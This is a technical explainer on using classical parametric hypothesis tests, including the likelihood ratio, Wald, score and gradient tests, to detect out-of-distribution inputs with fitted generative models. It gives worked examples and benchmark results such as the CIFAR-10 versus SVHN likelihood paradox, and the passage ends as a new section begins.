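# Classical parametric hypothesis tests for out-of-distribution detection with a fitted generative model

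## Background: models of clean data and the logic of a test

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the problem of deciding whether a new input comes from the same source as the data used to build a system. For example, an image classifier trained to sort small photographs into ten classes, including dogs, trucks and ships, always outputs probabilities over those ten classes. If it receives a photograph of a house number, it still returns one of the ten labels, possibly with high confidence. The house number is an OOD input, while a new photograph of a truck from the same collection as the training data is in-distribution. The classifier's operator would like to catch the house number before the classifier labels it, but usually has only clean data and no examples of the OOD inputs that might arrive.

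One approach is to fit a probability model to the clean data and judge each new input by it. The model assigns every possible input a likelihood, and it is called generative because one can also draw new samples from it. In *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022) treat the judgement as a classical hypothesis test, where the hypothesis is that the input came from the fitted model. The test also needs a statistic, which is a number computed from the input. The natural candidate is the likelihood itself, but it fails badly on images of house numbers.

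### Fitting the model

The simplest case is a single Gaussian variable with two parameters, a mean μ and a variance σ². Its log-likelihood at a point x is

$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Maximum likelihood fitting finds the μ and σ² that maximize the sum of the log density over the clean data. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives μ as the average of the data and σ² as the average squared distance from μ. Suppose the variable is the brightness of a photograph on some scale, and four clean photographs measure 93, 99, 101 and 107. Then μ = 100 and σ² = (49 + 1 + 1 + 49)/4 = 25, so the standard deviation σ is 5. (Four points are too few for a real fit, but they keep the arithmetic short.) In the general notation, the parameters are θ = (μ, σ²) and their fitted value is θ0 = (100, 25).

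For a continuous variable, p(x) is a density, which must be integrated over a region to give a probability. So an input can have the highest density and still be of a kind that almost never occurs, if the region around it is small enough.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 variables, and models for such images have millions of parameters, but the same fitting principle mostly applies. Model families differ in how they make log p(x) computable. An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN puts the pixel values in a fixed order and predicts each from the ones before it. The log-likelihood of an image is then exactly the sum of the log-probabilities of its actual pixel values.

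A normalizing flow is an invertible network f that turns an image x into a noise vector z of the same length, which should look like a draw from a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula gives the exact likelihood:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The second term accounts for how much f stretches or squeezes space around x. Many of the early experiments use Glow, a flow from 2018. In newer continuous flows, often trained by flow matching, a network defines a velocity at every point. A differential equation solver moves noise along those velocities until it becomes an image. Running the solver backwards recovers z, and the determinant term becomes an integral along the path.

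A variational autoencoder (VAE) generates each image from a hidden code. Computing p(x) exactly would require integrating over all codes, which is infeasible. Instead, a second network proposes plausible codes for the image, and these are used to compute a lower bound on log p(x). Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images step by step, and their training objective also gives a lower bound. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) describes how to compute the likelihood itself by replacing the random denoising process with a deterministic differential equation that has the same distribution at every moment, then proceeding as for a continuous flow. The result is exact up to the accuracy of the solver. Generative adversarial networks do not provide a tractable likelihood.

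### The parts of a test

Suppose a new photograph has brightness x = 112. The null hypothesis is that it comes from the same source as the clean photographs, which in the toy example is a Gaussian with mean 100 and standard deviation 5. The alternative hypothesis is that it comes from somewhere else. A test statistic reduces the input to one number, which is used to decide whether to reject the null hypothesis. A sensible choice here is T = |x − 100|/5, the distance from the mean in standard deviations, which equals 2.4. The test is one-sided in T because only large values of T count against the null hypothesis, although x may be either too high or too low.

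The p-value is the probability, if the null is true, of a statistic at least as large as the one observed. For T = 2.4 it is about 0.016. It is often misread as the probability that the null is true. The tester fixes a level α in advance and flags the input if the p-value is at most α. With α = 0.05, the test flags any input below 90.2 or above 109.8, including 112.

The false positive rate, also called the type I error rate, is the probability that the test flags an in-distribution input, here 5%. A p-value is valid if, under the null, its probability of being at or below any level α is at most α. The p-value in the example is strictly valid only if 100 and 5 are the true values, not estimates from four points. Neural networks have no table of tail probabilities, so Bergamin and colleagues compute the statistic on a calibration set, which is clean data kept out of training, and take the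 p-value from the share of those inputs with a larger statistic.

Power is the probability that the test flags an OOD input, and it depends on the distribution the OOD inputs come from. If they follow a Gaussian with the same spread as the clean data, the brightness test flags 85% of them when their mean is 115 and 17% when it is 105. If they have mean 100 and a standard deviation of 1, the test flags practically none, which is worse than flagging one input in twenty at random, because those inputs all lie near the peak of the fitted density.

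### Bishop's threshold

In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), Christopher Bishop fits a density to a neural network's training inputs and distrusts any new input whose likelihood falls below a threshold. He applies this rule to monitoring oil flow in pipelines. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) describes the same rule by defining regular points as those with density above some λ, chosen, for example, so that they hold 95% of the probability.

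This is already a hypothesis test. *When lookout sees crackle* (2026) writes it that way, using the negative log density (the "surprisal") as the statistic and flagging an input when its p-value is below α. In the brightness example, a density threshold of λ ≈ 0.0117 flags the same inputs as before, those below 90.2 or above 109.8. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017) notes that the density-based p-value is equivalent to the two-sided z-score for any single Gaussian variable.

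The choice to flag low-density regions needs a justification because, as Le Lan and Dinh point out, infinitely many regions contain 95% of a distribution. A test could instead flag only the upper tail, or only the brightness values between 99.69 and 100.31, which lie at the peak of the density and also contain 5% of the clean data. This last test has a power of about 25% against the narrow source with standard deviation 1, where Bishop's rule has none, although flagging the peak looks absurd. All these tests have the same false positive rate and differ only in which sources they detect.

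Järve and colleagues give the best argument for Bishop's density rule. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most powerful statistic at every false positive rate is the ratio of the OOD density to the in-distribution density. If OOD inputs are spread uniformly over the input space, the numerator is constant, so ranking inputs by this ratio is the same as ranking them by low likelihood, and the rule is optimal. Uniformity is a strange assumption for photographs, because images with uniformly random pixels look like television static, unlike OOD images such as photographs of house numbers.

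### House numbers that look more likely than the training data

Researchers usually test OOD detectors on pairs of public image collections. They fit the model to the training images of one collection, then compare that collection's test images with those of another. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of animals and vehicles in ten classes, with 10,000 set aside for testing. SVHN contains house numbers cropped from Google Street View. CelebA contains more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, which researchers often shrink to 32 by 32 pixels to match CIFAR-10 and SVHN. MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (items of clothing) contain smaller, greyscale images.

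The usual metric is the AUROC, the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random in-distribution input. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. The AUROC requires no threshold, so it is convenient for comparing statistics, but it doesn't give the false positive rate of a detector in use. When a lower likelihood means a higher OOD score, an AUROC below 0.5 means that OOD inputs tend to have higher likelihoods than in-distribution inputs.

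Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and computed likelihoods for test images from CIFAR-10 and from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. They expressed these in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so lower means more likely. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and SVHN images 2.389. Over 3,072 dimensions, this means the average log-likelihood was about 3,300 bits per image higher for SVHN. The whole histogram of SVHN likelihoods was shifted upwards, so a few unusual images could not explain the gap. Stopping the training early did not help.

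The same thing happened with a PixelCNN and a VAE, and with other pairs of datasets. A Glow model trained on FashionMNIST gave 2.958 bits per dimension on clothing and 1.833 on MNIST digits. Models trained on CelebA or ImageNet also assigned higher likelihood to SVHN than to their own data. A model trained on SVHN, however, did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images.

*WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) independently reported the CIFAR-10 and SVHN reversal at about the same time. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) later reproduced it with Glow and extended it to a diffusion model, using the likelihood from one denoising step. In the 2024 experiments, the training set had surprisingly little effect on which test set received the highest likelihood.

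The problem persists with better generative models. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, trained flow-matching models on three of the collections. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tested the same pairs with a residual flow, an older design. The plain likelihood gave the following AUROCs.

| Trained on | OOD data | Flow matching, Bomatter and colleagues | Residual flow, Kim and Yoon |
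|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.026 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.016 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.635 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.582 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.997 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.999 |

An AUROC of 0.105 means that the house-number image has a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 photograph in roughly nine pairs out of ten. Bomatter and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 model on damaged CIFAR-10 images. The AUROC was 1.00 after rounding for added Gaussian noise but only 0.20 for Gaussian blur, so a blurred photograph usually gets a higher likelihood than an undamaged one.

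Likelihood does better outside images. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, ran a flow on 47 tabular datasets, most with fewer than 100 features. Its likelihood reached a mean AUROC of 0.858, the best of the 14 methods they compared. They conclude that the failure is rare in such data. The high mean is more convincing evidence than the rarity of failures by their criterion, which is lenient. They count a failure only if most competing methods do better than the likelihood and even the smallest of their winning margins is substantial, so a single narrow win by a competitor is enough to rule one out. On the yeast dataset, the flow's AUROC was below 0.5 and still did not count as a failure.

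### From one statistic to many

The house numbers don't affect the test's false positive rate, but the test has little power to detect them. A threshold set to flag 5% of held-out CIFAR-10 photographs still flags 5% of new ones. At that false positive rate, an AUROC of 0.105 limits power to about 11%, and the residual flow's AUROC of 0.026 limits it to less than 3%, which is below the 5% achieved by flagging inputs at random.

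Flagging high likelihoods instead of low ones would catch most house numbers, but it would miss noisy images, and for a model trained on SVHN it would turn a nearly perfect detector into a nearly useless one. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) observed that samples drawn from the CIFAR-10 model never resemble house numbers, even though the model assigns house numbers high likelihood. The model therefore does separate the two kinds of image in some sense, but the raw likelihood is a poor measure of the difference. They kept the null hypothesis and changed the statistic to the distance between an input's log-likelihood and the average for clean data.

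*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists other substitutes: likelihood ratios, corrections for image complexity, penalties for disagreement within an ensemble of models, and the gain in likelihood from refitting the model to the input. It also proposes a new measure. Bergamin and colleagues doubted that any single substitute would suffice, because every statistic's power depends on the source of the OOD data, which is unknown. They returned to the classical parametric tests, some of which use both the value of the log-likelihood and its gradient with respect to the model's parameters.

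## What the null and alternative hypotheses say

In the formulation of Bergamin and colleagues, a model family is a set of densities p_θ, one for each value of the parameters θ. For the brightness example the family contains every Gaussian. For a PixelCNN it contains every distribution that some setting of the network's weights can produce. Fitting to clean data picks out one member, p_θ0. New inputs x̃₁, …, x̃ₙ then arrive, and the formulation assumes that they are independent draws from a member of the same family with an unknown parameter θ̃. The hypotheses are

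$$H_0: \tilde\theta = \theta_0 \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: \tilde\theta \neq \theta_0$$

and rejecting H₀ means declaring the new inputs OOD. With θ0 = (100, 25), the alternative covers every other pair of mean and variance, so it includes sources that are brighter, darker, more varied or more uniform than the clean photographs.

This turns a vague question about where an input came from into a question about a parameter, which statisticians have known how to test since the 1920s. It requires assuming that OOD inputs come from some member of the family and that clean inputs come from p_θ0. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly for photographs, and the one about clean inputs causes more problems.

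### One input or a batch

An operator who wants to keep house numbers away from an image classifier has to decide about each image separately, so n = 1. As Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) point out in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, most goodness-of-fit tests (tests of whether data fit a given distribution) evaluate a whole collection. Testing a collection gives much more power. Against a source with mean 105 and the usual standard deviation of 5, the brightness test flags a single photograph 17% of the time. The average of ten photographs has a standard error of 1.6, and a test on that average flags the batch 89% of the time.

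*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports similar growth on five tabular datasets. Its model is a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that gives exact probabilities. The test averages the likelihoods at many of the circuit's nodes over a batch, then compares these averages with their expected values under the model. At a nominal level of 5%, it flagged 4% of single OOD inputs, 72% of batches of ten and 99% of batches of a hundred.

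A batch test's hypotheses, by contrast, are about all n inputs collectively, and a batch in which one input comes from elsewhere fits neither. Suppose 99 clean photographs average exactly 100 and the hundredth has brightness 112. The batch average is 100.12, about a quarter of a standard error from its expected value, so the batch passes, although the single-input test would have flagged the odd photograph. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025), which deals with inputs that an attacker has altered to fool a classifier, uses a batch test that becomes unstable when batches are small. The paper suggests holding single inputs in a queue until enough have accumulated, which helps only if inputs that arrive close together tend to share a source.

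### OOD inputs outside the family

Suppose half the OOD photographs have a brightness of exactly 95 and the other half exactly 105. This distribution is not Gaussian, but its mean is 100 and its variance is 25, so the Gaussian that fits it best is p_θ0 itself. A test based on the sample mean and variance flags batches of these photographs less often than clean batches, however large the batches, even though a histogram of a handful of the photographs would show the difference.

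It is better to read H₁ as a choice of which departures the test is sensitive to than as a belief about OOD inputs. The Gaussian family makes the test sensitive to changes in mean and variance and to little else. The PixelCNN family is much richer. It includes models trained on house numbers as well as models trained on CIFAR-10, so some θ̃ describes house numbers at least roughly. The test's power depends on how much evidence a single image provides that θ̃ differs from θ0.

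With a batch, one can test the premise itself. *Composite Goodness-of-fit Tests with Kernels* (Key, 2021) tests the null hypothesis that the data come from some member of a parametric family. The procedure estimates the parameter and runs the test on the same data while keeping the correct false positive rate. Rejection means that the whole family is wrong for the batch. The test is of little use for n = 1, because a rich family nearly always has some member that fits one input very well.

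### The fitted model and the source of the clean data

Taken literally, the null hypothesis θ̃ = θ0 means that the new inputs come from the fitted model. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath instead write the null as x ~ P, where P is the distribution that produced the clean data, and the alternative as x ~ Q, for some Q in a set that excludes P. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) states the problem in the same way. The two nulls are equivalent only if p_θ0 equals P.

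Suppose the fitted model is N(0, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, while the clean data really follow N(0.1, 1). The error hardly matters when testing one input, since a two-sided test at the 5% level rejects 5.1% of clean inputs. But the average of 10,000 clean inputs has a standard error of 0.01 and lies close to 0.1, about ten standard errors from zero, so a test on that average is practically certain to reject. The rejection is correct under the fitted-model null, because the inputs don't come from N(0, 1), but it is a false positive under the data-source null.

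*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* measured both rates for the typicality test in its circuit experiments, using samples from the circuit as the reference. The table lists them alongside the Gaussian example. All tests have a nominal level of 5%.

| Inputs per batch | Gaussian example: clean batches rejected | Typicality: batches from the circuit rejected | Typicality: real clean batches rejected |
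|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 6.2% | 5.6% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 17.0% | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 88.5% | 5.0% | 75.3% |

For batches of 1,000, the typicality test flagged 85% of OOD batches but also 75% of clean ones. Even small clean batches can be rejected too often. On handwritten digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, the test rejected 8.5% of single clean digits. The mismatch also grows with input size. The proposed node-by-node test rejected 18% of clean batches of 1,000 small digits, but 82% at the full 28 by 28 pixels.

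It is hard to find out how wrong a fitted model is. The average log-likelihood on clean data splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[\log p_\theta(x)] = -H(P) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

Here H(P) is the entropy of the source, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL is zero only if the model is exactly right. Held-out data give an estimate of the left side. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) points out that the entropy of a distribution of photographs is unknown, so nobody can check whether the divergence is near zero. We can tell that one model is better than another, but not how much error remains. Even if the model family is right, θ0 is only an estimate. The fitted mean of 100, estimated from four photographs, has a standard error of 2.5. If the true mean is 103, the mean of a batch of 100 clean photographs will lie about six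 of its own standard errors from the fitted value.

One response is to widen the null. In *On the Robustness of Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Tests*, Liu and Briol (2024) argue that because all models are wrong, a goodness-of-fit test always rejects once the sample is large enough. They instead test whether the data come from a mild perturbation of the model, so their null is a ball of distributions around it. In the Gaussian example, a test whose null allows any mean between −0.15 and 0.15 would not reject the clean batches. However, the tester has to choose the ball's radius, which again requires some idea of how wrong the model is.

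Calibration on held-out clean data avoids this choice. The tester still computes the statistic from the fitted model but compares it with the values that clean inputs produce, so the test uses the data-source null. If the fitted model is N(0, 1), the data source is N(0.1, 1), and the statistic is the absolute value of the batch average, then clean batches of 10,000 inputs nearly always give values between 0.07 and 0.13. A value of 0.1 is therefore typical for a new clean batch.

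Calibration corrects the test's false positive rate but not its statistic, so a poor model still reduces power. For example, if an OOD source follows N(−0.1, 1), its batch averages lie 20 standard errors from those of the clean data, but the absolute values of the two sets of averages have the same distribution. The calibrated test therefore flags these OOD batches only at its false positive rate.

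In their typicality paper, Nalisnick and colleagues state the fitted-model null but set the threshold on held-out clean data. They also estimate the model's average log-likelihood from its training data rather than its own samples, because this gave markedly better detection. Bergamin and colleagues calibrate the same way, so in practice both groups test the data-source null.

The data-source null concerns where an input comes from, not what it depicts. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call an input OOD only if its class is absent from the training data. By that definition, a truck photographed with an unfamiliar camera is in-distribution if the training data include trucks, but the data-source null is false for it. Rejecting the null doesn't show whether the class or something else, such as the camera, has changed. Jaziri and colleagues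 found that several detectors separated CIFAR-10 well from a range of images that were altered or came from other sources, but that the detectors' scores were much worse at identifying the kind of OOD image.

### Alternatives that name a rival

The alternative θ̃ ≠ θ0 leaves open where OOD inputs come from. If it instead names a single distribution, there is a best test. Let the null be x ~ p₀ and the alternative x ~ p₁, both fully known. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with a false positive rate of at most α has more power than the one that rejects when

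$$\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)} > k$$

with k set so that the false positive rate is exactly α. The proof is short. Let R be the set of inputs that this test rejects and R′ the set that some competing test rejects. Write P₀ and P₁ for probabilities under the two hypotheses. Then

$$P_1(R\setminus R') \ge k\,P_0(R\setminus R') \ge k\,P_0(R'\setminus R) \ge P_1(R'\setminus R)$$

The outer inequalities hold because the ratio exceeds k inside R and nowhere else. The middle one holds because R has probability α under the null hypothesis and R′ has probability at most α. Adding the probability of the overlap to both ends shows that R has at least as much power as R′.

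For brightness, let the alternative be a Gaussian with mean 115 and standard deviation 5. The log-likelihood ratio is 0.6x − 64.5, which increases with x, so the most powerful 5% test flags everything above 108.2. It has 91% power against this alternative, compared with 85% for the two-sided test. Against a source with mean 85, the two-sided test still has 85% power, but the one-sided test has almost none.

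OOD detection has no specified density p₁ for the alternative hypothesis. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, show that many published scores, including Bishop's density threshold, are likelihood ratios that use a stand-in for p₁, which they call an OOD proxy. They conclude that likelihood ratios are the principled method rather than a fix for a flawed one, and that the main task is choosing the proxy.

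Ren and colleagues assume that an input has independent background and semantic parts, such as the empty area around a garment and the garment itself. They randomly replace some of the pixels or letters in the training data, often 10–20%, and train a second model of the same design, the background model p_b, on the result. The replacements destroy the semantic structure but leave the general statistics. Their score is log p_θ0(x) − log p_b(x), and low values count as OOD. If both models describe backgrounds equally well, the background terms cancel. In 2019, this score raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 for FashionMNIST against MNIST, and from 0.095 to 0.930 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The gain was smaller on bacterial DNA fragments, from 0.626 to 0.755, with newly discovered classes as the OOD data.

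A file compressor can also act as the rival. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, noticed that simple images get high likelihoods almost regardless of content. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between log-likelihood and compressed size was below −0.9. If a lossless compressor such as PNG needs L(x) bits for an image, one can treat 2^(−L(x)) as the probability that the compressor assigns to it. The score is then

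$$S(x) = -\log_2 p_{\theta_0}(x) - L(x)$$

which is the logarithm of the compressor's probability divided by the model's. A house number compresses well, so the rival explains it better than its high likelihood under the model would suggest. With Glow, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 0.083 to 0.950. Serrà and colleagues mention flagging any input with S > 0, which amounts to asking which of the two explains it better. That rule has no set false positive rate, so a test at level α needs a quantile of S on clean data instead.

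Bergamin and colleagues object that these methods require knowledge of the OOD data, either to choose how to damage the inputs or to choose the compressor. For the background model, Ren and colleagues tuned the share of replaced pixels on other OOD data (greyscale CIFAR-10 images in the SVHN experiment), though they also show that simulated OOD data can be used instead. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) adds that not every image splits into background and content, and that random damage lacks a principled justification. The paper instead uses a rival model limited to small neighbourhoods of pixels.

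*Resultant* (2024) shows when the background ratio helps. Subtracting log p_b changes the gap between the average scores of clean and OOD inputs by the average of log p_b on OOD inputs minus its average on clean inputs. The gap therefore widens only if the background model gives OOD inputs the higher average log-likelihood. House numbers meet this condition, but many other OOD inputs do not.

A bad rival can make detection much worse. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) reports results for a VAE trained on FashionMNIST. Against MNIST, plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.165, the background ratio 0.864 and the compressor score 0.932. But against SVHN, the background ratio lowered the AUROC from 0.998 to 0.546. On random noise, the compressor score lowered it from 1.000 to 0.490, probably because noise hardly compresses, so the rival gives it a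 low likelihood too. Serrà and colleagues had detected noise perfectly with Glow and PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, so the damage also depends on the fitted model.

For text, a better alternative model is available. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compares an input's likelihood under a language model finetuned on the clean data with its likelihood under the same model before finetuning. When Llama-7B was finetuned on newsgroup posts and tested with sentences from film reviews as the OOD data, the likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.008 and the likelihood ratio had an AUROC of 1.000. This alternative assumes that OOD inputs are ordinary human language, which is a strong assumption but a plausible one for a system that people type into. Where no such general model is available, a collection of outliers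 can be used instead. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) does this for individual pixels.

### Tests that name no rival

An omnibus test uses no information about the OOD distribution. Nalisnick and colleagues designed the typicality test this way and contrast it with likelihood ratios, which need an explicit alternative. But an omnibus test still has more power against some alternatives than others. For example, suppose the OOD data come from an equal mixture of two Gaussians with means 85 and 115, both with standard deviation 5. The mixture's density divided by that of the fitted model is proportional to cosh(0.6(x − 100)), which increases with the distance of x from 100. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the two-sided brightness test is therefore the most powerful test against this mixture. So the objection that specifying an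 alternative builds in assumptions also applies to some degree to omnibus tests, whose assumptions are harder to see.

Some batch statistics can detect a wider range of alternatives. *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* (2026) describes Stein discrepancies, which measure the distance between a sample and a model. Some of them are zero only if the two distributions are identical, so a test based on one of these can detect any departure from the fitted model, given enough data. Those departures include the model's own errors, so when the null is the fitted model, the test is also more certain to reject in-distribution batches. For single images, Bomatter and colleagues test whether a flow's noise vector looks like a draw from its Gaussian, also without a specified alternative or any OOD data.

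The two-sample formulation drops the assumption that the fitted model is correct. Its null hypothesis is that the new inputs come from the same distribution as the clean sample. Bergamin and colleagues test this with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance between the average feature vectors of the two samples, using features from the fitted model. If the only feature is log p_θ0(x), the MMD equals the typicality statistic. A poor model gives poor features, but its errors affect both samples equally because clean and new inputs pass through the same model.

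This protection depends on using real clean data as the reference. In the experiments of *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, an MMD test that used samples from the circuit instead rejected 81% of clean batches of 1,000. A two-sample test with model-based features can also miss some alternatives. Bergamin and colleagues note that the averages of their features can agree even when the distributions differ, which makes the MMD zero.

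## Four classical test statistics and why large values count against the null

Testing θ̃ = θ0 against θ̃ ≠ θ0 requires a statistic that grows when parameters other than θ0 fit the new data better. The four standard choices are the likelihood ratio statistic (Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, 1928), the Wald statistic (Abraham Wald, 1943), the score statistic (C. R. Rao, 1948) and the gradient statistic (George Terrell, 2002). Bergamin and colleagues considered all four for OOD detection and kept only the score statistic, mainly because the others require fitting a model to the new input.

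### Four measurements on one curve

All four start from the log-likelihood of the new inputs, with the inputs held fixed and the parameters free to vary:

$$\ell(\theta) = \log p_\theta(\tilde x_1, \dots, \tilde x_n)$$

Let θ̂ be the parameter value that maximizes ℓ, so θ̂ is to the new inputs what θ0 is to the clean data. The score ∇ℓ(θ) is the vector of derivatives of ℓ, one for each parameter. The Fisher information I(θ) is the matrix of expected products of the score's components, where the expectation is over data drawn from p_θ. The statistics are

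$$S_{LR} = 2\big(\ell(\hat\theta) - \ell(\theta_0)\big) \qquad\qquad S_W = (\hat\theta - \theta_0)^T I(\hat\theta)\,(\hat\theta - \theta_0)$$

$$S_S = \nabla\ell(\theta_0)^T I(\theta_0)^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(\theta_0) \qquad\qquad S_G = \nabla\ell(\theta_0)^T(\hat\theta - \theta_0)$$

for the likelihood ratio, Wald, score and gradient tests. The superscript T marks a transpose, so aᵀb is the sum of the products of matching components.

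With a single parameter, ℓ is a curve with its peak at θ̂, and θ0 lies on the slope. Buse (1982), in *The Likelihood Ratio, Wald, and Lagrange Multiplier Tests*, compares the first three tests to working out how far a point on a hill lies below the summit. The likelihood ratio test uses the difference in height between the summit and θ0. The Wald test uses the horizontal distance between them and the curvature at the summit. The score test, which economists call the Lagrange multiplier test, uses the slope at θ0 and the rate at which the slope changes there. Terrell's gradient statistic multiplies the slope at θ0 by the horizontal distance to the summit.

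The Wald statistic multiplies the squared distance between θ̂ and θ0 by the curvature of the hill, because a more sharply curved hill drops further over a given distance. The score statistic divides the squared slope at θ0 by the curvature, because a more sharply curved hill with the same slope at θ0 levels off sooner, so its summit is closer. The standard formulas use the Fisher information, which is the average curvature over data from the model, instead of the curvature for the data at hand.

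Suppose a coin lands heads 11 times in 12 tosses and the null hypothesis is that it is fair. Let θ be the log-odds of heads, so θ0 = 0 and θ̂ = log 11 ≈ 2.40. The log-likelihood is −8.32 at θ0 and −3.44 at θ̂, so the likelihood ratio statistic is 9.8. The slope of the log-likelihood at θ0 is 11 − 6 = 5 and the Fisher information there is 3, so the score statistic is 5²/3 ≈ 8.3. The table gives all four statistics for 11 heads and for 12.

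| Statistic | What it measures | 11 heads in 12 | 12 heads in 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | Drop in height from θ̂ to θ0 | 9.8 | 16.6 |
| Wald | Distance from θ0 to θ̂, scaled by the information at θ̂ | 5.3 | tends to 0 |
| Score | Slope at θ0, scaled by the information at θ0 | 8.3 | 12.0 |
| Gradient | Slope at θ0 times the distance to θ̂ | 12.0 | infinite |

*Wald, score, LRT* (2019) explains the differences by plotting the slope of ℓ rather than ℓ itself. The slope falls from 5 at θ0 to zero at θ̂, and the likelihood ratio statistic is twice the area under this curve. The score statistic replaces that area with the area of a triangle whose sloping side is tangent to the curve at θ0, and the Wald statistic uses the tangent at θ̂ instead. The gradient statistic uses the triangle whose sloping side joins the two ends of the curve. The closer θ̂ is to θ0, the straighter the curve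 between them and the better the four areas agree. If the coin's true bias is fixed and large, the areas can still differ greatly however many times one tosses it.

With 12 heads the curve has no maximum, because a larger θ always fits better. The Wald statistic fails here because, as θ̂ grows, the information at θ̂ shrinks faster than the squared distance from θ0 grows, so the most extreme possible result gives a statistic near zero. The score statistic remains well behaved because it depends only on the curve at θ0.

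Terrell's statistic, S_G, combines the other two. The Wald statistic is the squared length of the vector I^(1/2)(θ̂ − θ0), and the score statistic is the squared length of I^(−1/2)∇ℓ(θ0). If both use the same I, the inner product of these vectors is S_G, and the information matrix cancels. *Gradient statistic* (2012) counts this as its main advantage over the Wald and score statistics. But S_G is not a square, so it can be negative. *The local power of the gradient test* (Lemonte and Ferrari, 2010) cites Terrell's remark that it is "not transparently non-negative". If the log-likelihood is concave, with a single dome shape, then S_G ≥ 0. But neural networks have log-likelihoods with many peaks, and S_G is negative if the slope at θ0 points towards a lower peak while θ̂ is at a higher one on the other side of θ0.

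### A Gaussian for which all four agree

If ℓ is exactly quadratic in the parameters, its slope is linear and the four statistics are identical. Buse proves this for the first three, using the mean of a Gaussian with known variance as the example, and the gradient statistic has the same value.

The same holds in many dimensions. Let the family contain every Gaussian in D = 100 dimensions whose coordinates are independent with variance 1, so that the only parameter is the mean vector θ, and let θ0 = 0. A single input x̃ arrives with squared length ‖x̃‖² = 140. Its log-likelihood is

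$$\ell(\theta) = -\tfrac{D}{2}\log(2\pi) - \tfrac12\|\tilde x - \theta\|^2$$

The maximum is at θ̂ = x̃, the score at θ0 is x̃ and the Fisher information is the identity matrix. So:

- S_LR = 2(½ · 140 − 0) = 140, because ℓ falls by 70 between θ̂ and θ0.
- S_W = x̃ᵀx̃ = 140, the squared distance from θ̂ to the origin.
- S_S = x̃ᵀx̃ = 140, the squared length of the score.
- S_G = x̃ᵀx̃ = 140, the score multiplied by the displacement.

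Under the null hypothesis, ‖x̃‖² is a sum of 100 squared standard Gaussian variables, so it follows a chi-squared distribution with 100 degrees of freedom. That distribution has mean 100 and standard deviation about 14, and the probability of a value of 140 or more is 0.005. A test at the 5% or 1% level therefore flags the input.

In this example the chi-squared distribution is exact for a single input. In general it is a large-sample approximation that depends on regularity conditions. *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (Brazzale and Mameli, 2022) reviews the many settings where those conditions fail. *A novel finite-sample testing procedure for composite null hypotheses via pointwise rejection* (Park and Wang, 2026) notes that the approximation is often substantially biased in small samples. For the 11 heads, the approximation gives p-values between 0.0005 (gradient) and 0.02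 (Wald), while the exact two-sided p-value is 0.006.

### One-sided in the statistic, two-sided in the parameter

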